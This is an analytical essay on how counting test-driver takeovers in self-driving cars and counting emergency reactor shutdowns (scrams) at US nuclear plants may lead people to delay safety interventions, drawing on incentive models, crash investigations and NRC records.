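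A reviewer could instead ask the driver what she saw and why she acted. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, distinguishes between holding people accountable for their efforts and for their results. Judging the driver by her effort seems fairer, since she cannot control what the car or the cyclist does next. But in three experiments reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), accountability for effort improved judgement in fairly simple tasks, where people could consider each piece of information separately, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on the others. Cues in street traffic often depend on each other. A cyclist's glance over the shoulder, for example, means something different beside a parked van than on an empty road.

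### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

A count of takeovers can also draw effort away from work that the count does not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output and their workers respond strongly to bonuses. Part of their answer is that most jobs include several tasks, and employers can measure some much better than others.

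Suppose a test driver divides her effort between avoiding needless takeovers (e₁) and catching the car's errors (e₂). The two tasks are equally tiring, so how tired she gets depends only on her total effort, e₁ + e₂. The company can measure e₁ from its logs and pays a bonus b for each unit of it, but it pays nothing for e₂ because missed errors rarely leave a trace. If she moves one unit of effort from catching errors to avoiding needless takeovers, she gains b and is no more tired. She therefore does best to keep moving effort until e₂ is zero, however small the bonus is. With a fixed wage, she has no financial reason to favour either task, and if she is willing to make some effort without a bonus, she can divide it as the company asks.

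A real driver would not stop watching for errors, because she doesn't want to crash. The model also doesn't show how many companies reward or criticise drivers for their takeovers. But it does imply that a company that cannot measure missed errors should be careful about rewarding low counts, even if the counts are perfectly accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered dividing tasks between workers according to how easily each task can be measured. For test cars, engineers could be accountable for the disengagement rate and drivers only for safe supervision.

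### What people learn from a lucky escape

Experience of near misses can also change the supervisor's estimate of p. In the first experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and people working for NASA to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure, or a near miss, in which chance prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

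Dillon and Tinsley then asked people to make risky decisions themselves in a Mars rover simulation. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph describing earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Giving people an accurate failure rate might therefore not be enough to correct the effect.

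*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss more narrowly than a safety department would. It includes only good outcomes that depended on chance and excludes disasters that someone averted by a last-minute effort. Under this definition, a driver who waits too long to take over has a near miss if the cyclist happens to swerve away, but a takeover that saves the cyclist does not count. The experiments are therefore most relevant to drivers who hold back and avoid a collision by luck, and a report of takeovers leaves those cases out.

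This could make a delay grow over time. Suppose the burden of reporting has raised the risk at which a driver takes over to 5%, and a series of harmless escapes then halves the risk she feels. She now takes over when the risk feels like 5% but is really 10%, which adds another half second if the risk is still doubling every half second. Each further escape may reassure her more.

The way a report describes an event may also influence its readers. Tinsley and colleagues found that people became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, but more cautious when they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened. Readers are more likely to see an event as a near-disaster if the log records that the car was three metres from the cyclist and had not begun to brake than if it reads "precautionary takeover, no contact". The researchers studied hazards such as hurricanes,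 so applying their result to driving logs is an extrapolation, but recording the distance takes a company little effort.

### Predictions for different reporting rules

The table applies the model to several ways of treating takeovers and missed interventions. The assumptions are the same as before: c is 1, L is 100, and the perceived risk doubles every half second. When a cost or penalty follows only some of the time, r and m are averages.

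| Rule | r | m | Threshold | Change in timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report, or an automatic record without consequences | 0 | 0 | 1% | None |
| Every takeover counts against the driver | 4 | 0 | 5% | 1.2 s later |
| One takeover in four counts against her | 1 | 0 | 2% | 0.5 s later |
| Only missed interventions count against her | 0 | 400 | 0.2% | 1.2 s earlier |
| Both count against her | 4 | 400 | 1% | None |
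| Both count, but the company detects only one missed intervention in four | 4 | 100 | 2.5% | 0.7 s later |

California's 2026 rule counts only takeovers in response to a system failure. If companies pass any of the pressure on to their drivers, the rule most resembles the case in which one takeover in four counts. The chance that a takeover will count is enough to raise a driver's threshold for taking over a little. A company can remove this effect by never holding a reportable takeover against the driver.

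Penalising missed interventions can offset the burden of reporting, but only if the company detects them. If it detects one in four, it would have to raise the penalty from 400 to 1,600 to restore the 1% threshold. Such a penalty would also give drivers a strong reason to hide near misses. Drivers penalised only for missed interventions take over earlier and more often, which protects the cyclist but interrupts many drives that the car would have handled well.

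The table doesn't account for changes in attention. If the accountability experiments with students carry over to test drivers, a rule that holds drivers accountable for how well they supervised, including what they missed, should shift takeovers earlier by more than the table shows. A rule that counts only takeovers is less likely to do so.

How quickly a hazard develops also makes a large difference. When the threshold undergoes the same rise from 1% to 5%, a driver acts 4.6 seconds later if the risk doubles every two seconds, but about a quarter of a second later if it doubles every tenth of a second. A reporting cost should therefore mostly delay or eliminate takeovers in situations that build up slowly. But growing trust in the car would produce the same pattern, because halving the risk a driver perceives affects her timing in the same way as doubling her threshold.

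## Test drivers whose takeovers were counted

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer, argued on his blog, Safe Autonomy, that California's disengagement reports could make road testing more dangerous. A company that tells its drivers to take over early will publish a worse rate than one whose drivers wait. Journalists rank companies by that rate, and a company's next round of funding may depend on it, so managers have a reason to ask drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. Koopman thought this could happen without anyone intending harm, because people under competitive pressure can convince themselves that a borderline situation is probably safe enough.

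Koopman's example is a test car that is about to run a red light late at night. The driver knows that the company wants good numbers, sees no cross traffic and lets the car go through. Koopman said the example was made up, and he did not accuse any company of doing this. He also noted that a company that trained its drivers to be more careful might see its disengagements rise and look worse as a result. He wanted states to stop requiring the reports and to collect measures of how safely companies test, such as crashes.

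Brad Templeton (2019) made much the same complaint in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*. He thought the state was measuring the quality of prototypes, while the public cares about the safety of the tests. He also thought it was pushing companies to do things that may be unsafe. When a reader asked whether any safety measure could avoid perverse incentives, Templeton agreed that this was very hard. He suggested that, in the early years, a robot's crash should cost two or three times as much as the same crash by a negligent human driver. This surcharge would give companies a reason to want early takeovers, because a needless takeover would cost them nothing extra. But most missed takeovers do not end in a crash, so the surcharge would rarely apply.

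Neither writer offered observations of drivers. Their argument assumes that a company cares enough about the published number to change what it asks of its drivers, and that the drivers then do as it asks. Former test drivers have given evidence on the second assumption, but there is much less evidence for the first.

### Drivers trained to wait

The Tesla test drivers who felt pressure to let risky situations continue belonged to a team called Project Rodeo. In October 2024, Business Insider published interviews with nine current and former team members and three engineers who worked on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, and The Drive summarised them. Most of the interviewees asked to remain anonymous. The team's "golden manual" drivers followed the rules of the road and used no driver assistance. Its "critical intervention" drivers let the software handle the whole drive and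 stepped in only to prevent a collision.

John Bernal, a former test driver, said he was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard. Another driver recalled that his car came within three feet of a cyclist before he hit the brakes. The cyclist jumped off his bike in terror, and the trainer in the car called the driver's late reaction "perfect". Drivers in other groups also felt they had to let risky situations continue if they wanted to keep their jobs. None of the people interviewed had been in a crash involving the software.

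These accounts are the clearest evidence that an employer can change when test drivers take over. They come from a few people who chose to speak to a reporter, and nobody measured how long the drivers waited. Still, the details are specific, and a former engineer confirmed that the team wanted late takeovers for the sake of the data.

That reason differs from the one Koopman and Templeton feared. A late takeover adds as much to the count as an early one, so a company that wants a low count gains only if the takeover never happens. A company that wants data is content with a late takeover, as the trainer's remark about the cyclist shows. Either motive can still lower the disengagement rate, because a driver who waits will sometimes find that the car recovers by itself. For a company that has its drivers wait in order to get better data, the lower rate would be a side effect, and abolishing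 the public reports would not end the policy.

Google replayed takeovers in a simulator, which lets engineers estimate what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over early. This could reduce the demand for late takeovers, though engineers may trust the estimate less than the real event. A former Tesla engineer compared intervening early to a parent never letting go of a child's bicycle.

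### What drivers in China said

For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 test drivers from eight Chinese companies between March and July 2022. The cars recorded each takeover so that engineers could look for faults, and the drivers had to balance safety against the quality of these data. Companies that put efficient testing and good data first tended to ask for fewer or later takeovers. One driver said his company wanted him to be "less sensitive to takeovers" so that it could learn how the car reacted. Companies that put safety first asked for early takeovers, and another driver's manager warned that anyone who tested the car's limits was risking company property and their own safety.

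Most drivers followed these instructions when there was no emergency, but said they would ignore them in one. In a risky situation, 21 of the 26 preferred to take control even if the car's decision might be right. Like the simulator study by Zhang and colleagues, this suggests that a company's wishes matter mostly when drivers have time to think.

The companies commonly appraised drivers by mileage, working hours and accident rate, with accidents counting most. Chu and colleagues do not list the number of takeovers among the common criteria. Eight drivers said their company would punish or even dismiss them for an accident. Chinese law also held the driver responsible for the car's traffic offences, and the police deducted points from the driver's licence. Most of these pressures encourage drivers to take over early.

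Some companies, however, accepted full responsibility for a collision if the driver had not interfered with the system, so a driver who expected a crash could avoid blame by doing nothing. One driver said that taking over just before an accident may mean sharing the blame for it, but not taking over means failing to do the job. The drivers who discussed this said they would take over anyway, even if it was too late to help.

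The study relies on what drivers were willing to tell a researcher. Nearly all of them said that supervising the car took more attention than driving it, and few said that their attention ever faded. Chu and colleagues suspected that some had not wanted to admit neglecting their duties, and the same doubt applies to what the drivers said about emergencies. One driver admitted that he occasionally let the car behave strangely on an empty road, out of curiosity, instead of taking over, even though he knew that the system might record it.

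Newer research covers other topics. TaskUs, an outsourcing company, interviewed operators who take manual control of autonomous vehicles and help passengers at the roadside, and used the interviews to propose ways to improve the operators' well-being and performance.

### Filling in the form

The work of recording a takeover could also discourage drivers from taking over, even when nobody criticises them for it. Nvidia's IncidentUI program, for example, keeps a car out of autonomous mode until the crew has submitted a survey. Mehta and colleagues describe a login screen where the driver and co-pilot enter their names before the drive. Nvidia's recorder then connects the names to that session's logs, so a manager could in principle count each person's takeovers. The students described the program's design but did not study whether anyone used it this way or whether crews changed their behaviour.

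Their new version also required the crew to complete a survey immediately after a takeover, before they could continue testing. If the co-pilot pressed the button to note an uncomfortable manoeuvre that had not led to a takeover, the crew could finish that survey after the session. The immediate survey probably gives a better account of the cause because the crew has had no time to forget it. But it also makes a takeover slightly more of a nuisance than a near miss in which the driver didn't take over. At a company that appraised drivers by the miles they covered in autonomous mode, the delay would also count against them.

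Uber's test cars had a lighter procedure, which the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described after a fatal crash in 2018. When a driver took over, two icons appeared on a tablet for ten seconds. The driver was supposed to press "Critical" if the situation was potentially hazardous and "Autonomy" if it was not, which usually meant the software had done something odd. On the evening of the crash, the driver took control after an alert, tagged the event and returned the car to autonomous mode ten seconds later. Drivers are unlikely to accept a greater risk of a collision to avoid a ten-second task.

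Uber told its drivers to report each disengagement of this kind to their supervisor after pulling over or finishing the route. This step may have mattered more than the previous one. The conversations could have been harmless or unpleasant, depending on the supervisor, but the investigators did not describe how they went.

### Uber before the crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had been watching its intervention rates closely for at least a year. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* listed three measures Uber tracked in 2017: miles per intervention, miles between interventions that avoided possible harm, and miles between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking. By March 2018, Uber was struggling to meet a target of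 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to company documents and two people familiar with the operation cited in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018).

Wakabayashi compared this with Waymo's figure of nearly 5,600 miles in California. The gap was large, but the two figures measure different things, because Waymo's covered only the disengagements it had classified as reportable. Uber did not have to publish its own figure, since Arizona law did not require companies to disclose such statistics (Lee, 2018), so any pressure the 13-mile target created came from inside the company.

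Uber's Arizona team was under some pressure to avoid interventions. The company's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving project before he became convinced of its importance. According to a New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018), the team saw his coming visit as a critical opportunity and wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. A team with that goal might encourage drivers to delay takeovers, but it could also work on the software or choose an easy route. The report does not establish that any driver delayed a takeover because of the visit or the target.

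Uber's instructions to its drivers are harder to interpret. According to the NTSB, the company expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the system had made an error or misclassified an object. Drivers who took this literally would have intervened very late. But the "Autonomy" icon was for takeovers in non-hazardous situations, so Uber evidently expected some of those too. Its procedures also required drivers to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal.

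The driver in Tempe was looking down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it, rather than watching the pedestrian and deciding to wait. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. When it detected the emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, it suppressed its own braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do, without alerting the driver. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

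The driver was not watching, so her estimate of the risk could not rise to the takeover threshold. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It named Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. None of its findings mentions the 13-mile target or a wish to reduce takeovers. The driver had received a reward for her performance in late 2017, but Uber said the reward was for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

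The crash is better evidence about complacency. The driver had completed the 11.2-mile test loop 73 times in autonomous mode. If Uber's cars had only just met the target of 13 miles per intervention on that loop, she would have seen about 60 interventions. The true number is unknown, but a driver can stop watching a car that is far from perfect. Late takeovers may therefore result from complacency rather than a reporting duty, even when the car still fails often.

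Recording events became part of the driver's job in the autumn of 2017. Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to drive and one to note events on a laptop. It gave both tasks to the driver because a tablet had made tagging simpler and the change let the company run more cars. Fortune (2018) reported that some employees had raised safety concerns. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person had increased the demands on the driver and taken away a safeguard. The driver in the crash told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its records contained no interaction during the last 19 minutes, so tagging did not distract her at the moment of the crash.

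The intervention rate might have prevented the switch to a single driver if it had been public. In Brad Ideas' *I get and review Tesla FSD*, Templeton wrote that most people thought one intervention every 13 miles was far too poor a record for a company to make that switch. Regulators can use a high rate to identify a car that needs closer supervision, even if they can learn little from a low one. Templeton neglects this use when he criticizes California's reports. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test, with a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, but did not ask the state to collect takeover counts.

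Uber tagged the takeovers its drivers made, and a camera in each car also let it check whether they were paying attention. Managers reviewed the recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe driver before the crash.

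### Better software, easier roads or more trust

A falling disengagement rate in California might still show that drivers had begun to hold back from taking over, if other explanations could be ruled out. Researchers have tried to separate the disengagements drivers start from those the car starts, which should help. If having to report disengagements makes drivers wait, the ones they start should become rarer relative to the ones the car starts.

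*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* reviews several studies of this kind. One found that months with many automatic disengagements also had many manual ones, and interpreted the pattern as a sign of drivers' trust in the car. But both numbers also rise in any month when a company drives more miles or picks harder roads, so the correlation is weak evidence of trust. Another study found that disengagements became more likely to be automatic over time. Koopman's argument predicts this change, but we would also expect it if drivers had come to trust the car, if the software had become better at detecting its own faults, or if the office had excluded more of the drivers' precautionary takeovers from the report.

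Published estimates of the share of disengagements started by people vary too much to settle the matter. In the studies the review covers, people started about half of Waymo's disengagements from 2014 to 2016 but 25% of those in a later sample of several companies. Khan and colleagues put the share at three quarters or more. Before 2018, some companies did not clearly state who had ended autonomous mode, so part of the variation may come from how researchers sorted the entries.

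Easier roads are a plausible explanation for fewer takeovers because companies choose where to test. Koopman imagined a car circling an empty block at four in the morning, covering many miles while its engineers learned very little. He also expected a company's takeover rate to get worse in the week it started testing in rain. A company's own records could be used to correct for these differences, but California's totals cannot. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times before the crash. If takeovers on one such loop become rarer at the same hour and in similar weather, a change of route cannot be the reason.

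A company could also hold the software constant for a short period by comparing the first and last weeks of a single version on the same loop. Any decline in takeovers would then come mostly from the drivers or from differences in traffic. The comparison would not show whether the drivers had learned what that version could handle, which is a good reason to take over less, or had become complacent. The drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed said that they had to relearn the car's behaviour after every update, so a company should expect some decline within each version even if nobody counts takeovers.

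### What the reaction times measured

California's reports for 2015 to 2017 included reaction times, which may indicate whether drivers were waiting to take over. The average was 0.83 to 0.87 seconds in the studies covered by *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*. The review gives an average braking reaction time of 1.13 seconds for car drivers and 0.60 seconds for motorcyclists. Test drivers responded quickly, at least when the car alerted them.

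That condition makes the figures nearly useless for detecting whether reporting affected how drivers responded. Once the alert came, the failure had to be reported even if the driver waited another second to take over. She had good reason to respond at once, whatever her managers thought about disengagements.

Changes in the average reaction time are also difficult to explain. A habit of waiting might lengthen reaction times, but so would growing trust. One study found shorter takeover times on local roads and freeways than elsewhere, so a company that moved its tests to different types of road could change its average without any change in its drivers. And since every car in the data was operating under California's reporting rule, these drivers can't be compared with a group not subject to it.

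The Tempe driver's employer had no duty to publish takeovers in Arizona, but her case is weak evidence for such a comparison because it is a single event. When her car alerted her about 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds later, a reaction time several times the California average. Uber's system also gave early warnings before it reached the edge of its mapped area, so a driver who knew she had time did not need to hurry.

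### Can drivers ignore the count?

Companies can answer Koopman's argument by telling drivers to take over freely, as Waymo said it did, and having engineers decide afterwards which events to report. The Chinese manager's insistence on prompt takeovers is some independent evidence that companies give such instructions.

The answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a driver learns what her employer wants from more than instructions. She also notices which takeovers her supervisor asks about and which colleagues get the better assignments. If drivers ignored the public count, their total takeovers, including the unreported ones, should fall no faster than better software and easier routes could explain.

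Sorting takeovers afterwards also does not answer Koopman's other objection. He described a company that counts a takeover only if a simulation shows that the car would have hit something. Its total would leave out a takeover in which the car would have missed a pedestrian by an inch, although most people would want to know about it. The public would get a misleading number even though the driver did exactly what she should have.

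### A comparison that could settle it

The most direct test would compare one company's drivers inside and outside California. Several companies could have supplied the data. Uber's testing sites included San Francisco, Pittsburgh and Tempe, and Lee said in 2018 that nobody outside Waymo and Cruise knew those two companies' figures for Arizona. The comparison would have to use every takeover in the internal logs, because office staff have already decided which takeovers to include in the filed totals.

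A simple comparison between states would not be enough, since San Francisco's streets are harder than those of suburban Phoenix. California's rule change in 2026 offers a better opportunity. A purely precautionary takeover in a properly working car no longer counts there, while nothing about that change affects drivers in Arizona. For a company that tests in both states with the same software, the effect of the old rule on takeovers would be roughly

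(California after − California before) − (Arizona after − Arizona before)

Suppose takeovers rise from 40 to 46 per 1,000 miles in California after the change, and from 42 to 43 in Arizona. California's increase is larger by 5 per 1,000 miles, which would suggest that the old rule had discouraged drivers from taking over. Statisticians call this method difference in differences. It removes any fixed gap between the two states, as well as the effect of changes that affect both equally, such as a software update, but it fails if the company moves to harder streets in only one state.

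A large company could collect enough takeovers quickly. It would need about 3,500 in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change at the usual 5% significance level. At one takeover every 13 miles, that is about 45,000 miles per group, and Uber's fleet was driving more than 20,000 miles a week in 2017. The calculation assumes that takeovers are independent, but some drivers take over much more often than others, so the company would need more data and many different drivers.

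Any additional takeovers might all be needless, so an increase alone would not prove that the old rule had been dangerous. The researchers would also have to replay the events to measure how close the car was to the hazard when the driver acted, and search the recordings for hazards in which the driver did not act. They should ask the drivers what they knew about the rule. If most had never heard of disengagement reports and their managers had never mentioned the rate, a finding of no effect would apply only to companies that keep the public count from their drivers.

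## Reactor operators whose emergency shutdowns are counted

Almost thirty years before California began counting disengagements, the US nuclear industry had a similar worry about reactor operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's nuclear power plants, counts their emergency shutdowns, known as scrams. Industry groups warned that an operator who knew this might hesitate to shut down a reactor in trouble. In 2000 the NRC agreed to test a different count.

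### Two ways to stop a reactor

A scram is an emergency shutdown that stops a reactor's chain reaction, usually by driving control rods quickly into the core. The reactor's protection system triggers an automatic scram when a measurement such as pressure or water level passes a set limit. An operator who sees trouble coming can order a manual scram before that happens.

The NRC's indicator uses figures from the previous four quarters:

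unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours = unplanned scrams × 7,000 / critical hours

A reactor is critical while it sustains a chain reaction. At 80% availability, 7,000 hours is roughly a year of operation. Manual and automatic scrams count equally, but scrams that are part of a test or a planned shutdown do not count.

The *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), the reporting manual of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, gives the example of a reactor with three scrams in 8,592 critical hours. Its indicator value is 3 × 7,000 / 8,592, or 2.4 scrams per 7,000 critical hours. The indicator is green up to 3.0, white above 3.0, yellow above 6.0 and red above 25.0. A fourth scram in the same number of hours would raise the value to 3.3 and turn the indicator from green to white.

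A plant rated green receives no additional oversight. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), a white result may lead to increased oversight, and a yellow result leads to specific NRC action. A red result means an unacceptable loss of safety margin. The NRC set the threshold between green and white so that about 95% of plants would be green.

A plant's first scram of the year leaves the indicator green, but its fourth can turn it white, so one more scram matters much more to some plants than to others. If the indicator makes operators hesitate to shut down a reactor, the hesitation should be greatest at plants that have already had three scrams that year.

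An operator also can't avoid a recorded scram by leaving the shutdown to the protection system, because automatic scrams count too. Waiting helps the plant's record only if the reactor recovers without any scram. If the protection system would eventually have stopped the reactor in three cases out of four, waiting avoids a recorded scram in only one of the four. The operator therefore has less incentive to wait than a test driver whose car has no second system to stop it.

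### The industry's first warnings

In July 1985 Zack Pate wrote to the NRC that "we cannot afford to have any operator feel concern over initiating a scram". Pate was president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that evaluates US plants. He feared that pressure from the regulator to reduce scrams would eventually lead someone to avoid a necessary one. In later letters he added that technicians might adjust their instruments less cautiously for the same reason.

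INPO helped utilities set goals for reducing automatic scrams, and the number per reactor fell by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988. It wanted the companies' own managers to use the scram counts, and it discussed them mainly with senior executives so that operators would not feel the pressure. It did not publish counts of manual scrams, because it thought this would make operators more worried about ordering one. In September 1989 Pate asked the NRC to stop tracking and publishing manual scrams too.

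As evidence, Pate cited in his letter an INPO review of 61 recent NRC plant assessments. It found that 37 mentioned automatic scrams, often treating a lower number as an improvement. He also wrote that in several events since early 1988, operators had been slow to order a manual scram when the reactor needed to shut down quickly. He conceded that these delays "cannot be directly attributed to NRC pressure", but noted that the NRC had emphasised scram trends at most of the plants involved.

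This link is weak because the NRC had mentioned scrams in 61% of all the assessments INPO reviewed, so most plants with prompt operators had probably received the same attention. Pate did not name the plants or say how long the operators had waited.

The letter contains better evidence about a different count, the backlog of maintenance orders. An NRC regional office had pressed one plant to reduce its backlog, and the staff became reluctant to submit new orders. When INPO's evaluators inspected the plant, an exceptionally large share of the defects they found were missing from the maintenance system. INPO was a party to the dispute, but its evaluators had at least compared the records with the equipment. The pressure made the plant's records less complete, but the case does not show that anyone was slower to shut down a reactor.

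The NRC's staff did not accept the general complaint. In *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*, Taylor (1989), the agency's acting executive director, told the commissioners that INPO's examples did not indicate widespread misuse. Taylor still planned to issue clearer guidance because people could misinterpret the indicators.

INPO had more success abroad. In May 1989 the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) adopted a first draft of international indicators that INPO had helped write. The draft counted only automatic scrams. INPO's history of the draft does not give WANO's reason for this choice, but the choice matches INPO's practice of not publishing manual scrams.

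Counting only automatic scrams reverses the incentive and encourages operators to act early. An operator who expects the protection system to act can keep the event out of the count by ordering a manual scram first. But this also makes the count harder to interpret, because automatic scrams may become rarer even if the plant runs no better.

### An objection three weeks before the launch

In 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced its old plant assessments with the Reactor Oversight Process, which combines inspections with a set of numerical indicators. One indicator counted scrams, or emergency shutdowns, both automatic and manual. On 13 March, 20 days before the new system was due to start, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) wrote to ask the NRC to leave manual scrams out.

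The commissioners' comments in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000) show some irritation at the timing. Richard Meserve, the chairman, noted that NEI's representative had not mentioned the matter at a public meeting a few days earlier. He understood that companies and other participants had discussed it at length while developing the indicators and had not thought operators would be discouraged. The companies apparently still disagreed about whether the problem was real.

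Jeffrey Merrifield had raised the question about a year before. Representatives of the NRC's staff, NEI and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a public interest group, all told him that manual and automatic scrams were equivalent in risk, and none of them was worried about unintended consequences. He had also asked many managers on plant visits, and none had expressed this concern. That is evidence against a widespread problem, though managers may not know what an operator thinks about in an emergency. INPO's letters also show that the objection was much older than the commissioners' surprise suggests.

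Nils Diaz was more sympathetic. He had argued for several years that the NRC should not restrict operators' safety actions by simply counting manual scrams, and he wanted it to focus on what had led the operator to act. Still, all five commissioners agreed to include manual scrams in the count at first and told the staff to review the issue quickly.

### The replacement and its 15-minute limit

The review led to a six-month pilot beginning in October 2000. Companies volunteered 21 reactors and reported under both the existing indicators and two replacements that the industry had proposed, one for all scrams and one for scrams in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat.

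The main replacement counted "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead of scrams. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) defined these as unplanned shutdowns in response to abnormal conditions, completed within 15 minutes of starting to insert control rods or otherwise slow the chain reaction. The definition did not mention who ordered the shutdown, and a manual scram takes far less than 15 minutes, so it would normally still have counted. The new name might have sounded less critical of the operator, but she would have had the same reason to hesitate before scramming the reactor.

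The time limit could also have given operators a reason to shut down slowly. An operator could have kept a shutdown out of the count by taking 16 minutes instead of 14. Delaying the decision to shut down would not have helped, because the clock started when the rods began to move.

The existing indicator has a similar gap, because inserting the rods at normal speed does not count as a scram under NEI's guideline. A slow shutdown may count as an unplanned power change, which is a separate indicator for changes of more than 20% of full power. Its first threshold is 6, compared with 3 for scrams, and it has no yellow or red band. Under either definition, a plant could therefore improve its record by shutting down slowly. But operators don't always have this choice, because emergency procedures can require a scram.

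The power-change indicator gives a plant a more obvious reason to wait. It counts a power change only if operators begin it less than 72 hours after discovering the problem, so a plant that can wait three days keeps the change off its record. NEI's guideline explains that planning a repair typically takes this long, so the limit makes sense as a way to separate planned work from sudden problems. The guideline also requires companies to keep evidence of when the problem was discovered and when the power change began.

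### What the pilot found

The NRC and the industry had agreed on five criteria in advance. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) gives the results.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the old and new main indicators produce different data? | The pilot plants reported the same eight scrams under both, but the new one would probably have missed 13 of the 92 scrams in 2000 |
| Are the data on lost heat removal comparable? | Two events under the new definition and none under the old, against an expected 2.42 |
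| Can companies report accurately without much clarification? | No: a simple clarification would have recovered only six of the 13 missing scrams |
| Does the replacement reduce unintended consequences without adding others? | No: it does not resolve the concern about hesitation |
| Does the reporting burden stay about the same? | Largely, but one of the two clarifications needed could add work |

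The perfect match in the first row is weak evidence that the new indicator captures every scram. An indicator that misses 13 scrams in 92 still has about a 30% chance of capturing all of any eight, since (79/92)⁸ is 0.30. The NRC found the weakness only because it also examined the event reports that companies had filed for 2000, before the pilot began, and those reports were more useful here than six months of new data.

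Both events involving lost heat removal should also have appeared under the old indicator, but the companies reported neither. The NRC attributed this to a poor definition. A company can therefore leave out reportable events without anyone trying to hide them. The agency later adopted the revised definition, even though it rejected the replacement indicators.

In March 2002 the NRC announced that it would keep counting manual scrams. It concluded that the replacements would miss events, would be complicated to fix, and would probably increase the risk of unintended consequences.

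### The hesitation nobody measured

The pilot compared two ways of counting shutdowns. It did not measure how long operators took to order them, or look for cases where they should have ordered one but didn't. The NRC's finding on unintended consequences was a judgement about the definitions and was not based on observations of operators.

The pilot could not have revealed a change in operators' behaviour, because the NRC continued to assess the plants on the existing indicators throughout and applied no thresholds to the trial data. An operator who was afraid of spoiling the plant's record in September 2000 had just as much reason to be afraid in November. The NRC showed that the proposed remedy was poor, but it did not establish whether operators were hesitating.

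As with disengagements, the share of scrams that operators start manually would be a useful clue, because it should fall if they hesitate. The NRC did not divide the 92 scrams of 2000 into manual and automatic when it reported the pilot's results. Comparing the years before and after 2000 would also be an imperfect test, because the agency was already publishing data on manual scrams in the 1980s. Better automatic controls or new procedures could also change the share.

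A better test would use plant records to measure the time between the first clear sign that a reactor needed a scram and the operator's order. Researchers could compare plants one scram away from the white band with plants further from it. Longer delays near the threshold would support the industry's fear, especially if operators at the same plants acted faster once old scrams had dropped out of the four-quarter count. The slow scrams in Pate's letter come closest to a documented case, but he did not claim that the NRC's count had caused them.

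Even if manual scrams had been removed from the indicator, an operator who dreads the questions after ordering one would still have faced them. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, a proposal for NEI, points out that the NRC follows up every unplanned scram with at least some inspection. Diaz's suggestion of concentrating on the causes might do more to reassure her, if inspectors made clear that they would not criticise a justified scram.

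### The 2026 proposal

California dropped its disengagement count in 2026, but the NRC's main indicator still includes manual scrams. Riti's proposal would not change that indicator and relies on it counting both manual and automatic scrams. NEI wants to abolish the separate indicator for scrams with complications, which replaced the indicator for lost heat removal in 2007. It counts scrams that require extra work from the operators, for instance because the main supply of cooling water is unavailable. More than one such scram within four quarters turns the indicator white.

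Riti argues that this indicator adds nothing, because the main one already counts the same scrams and inspectors already examine them. Companies also find it hard to apply. Four of the eight formal questions they had submitted to the NRC about the indicators since 2022 concerned this one. The proposal mentions operators' decisions only when it recounts the history of the earlier indicator, so the industry's stated case no longer includes the fear that operators might hesitate.

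The NRC's own tests of the indicator partly support each side. During development, the indicator identified every scram with enough information to classify in two sets of events that the NRC considered significant, so it can evidently separate serious scrams from routine ones. But the NRC already knew about those events, which fits Riti's complaint that the indicator only confirms what inspectors have found.

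Abolishing the indicator for complicated scrams (emergency shutdowns) could slightly reduce any pressure to hesitate. An operator who has just lost the main water supply may know that a scram will count as complicated, and a second such scram within a year would turn the indicator white. She has little reason to care about that when delay is dangerous, but the indicator adds a penalty in those situations.

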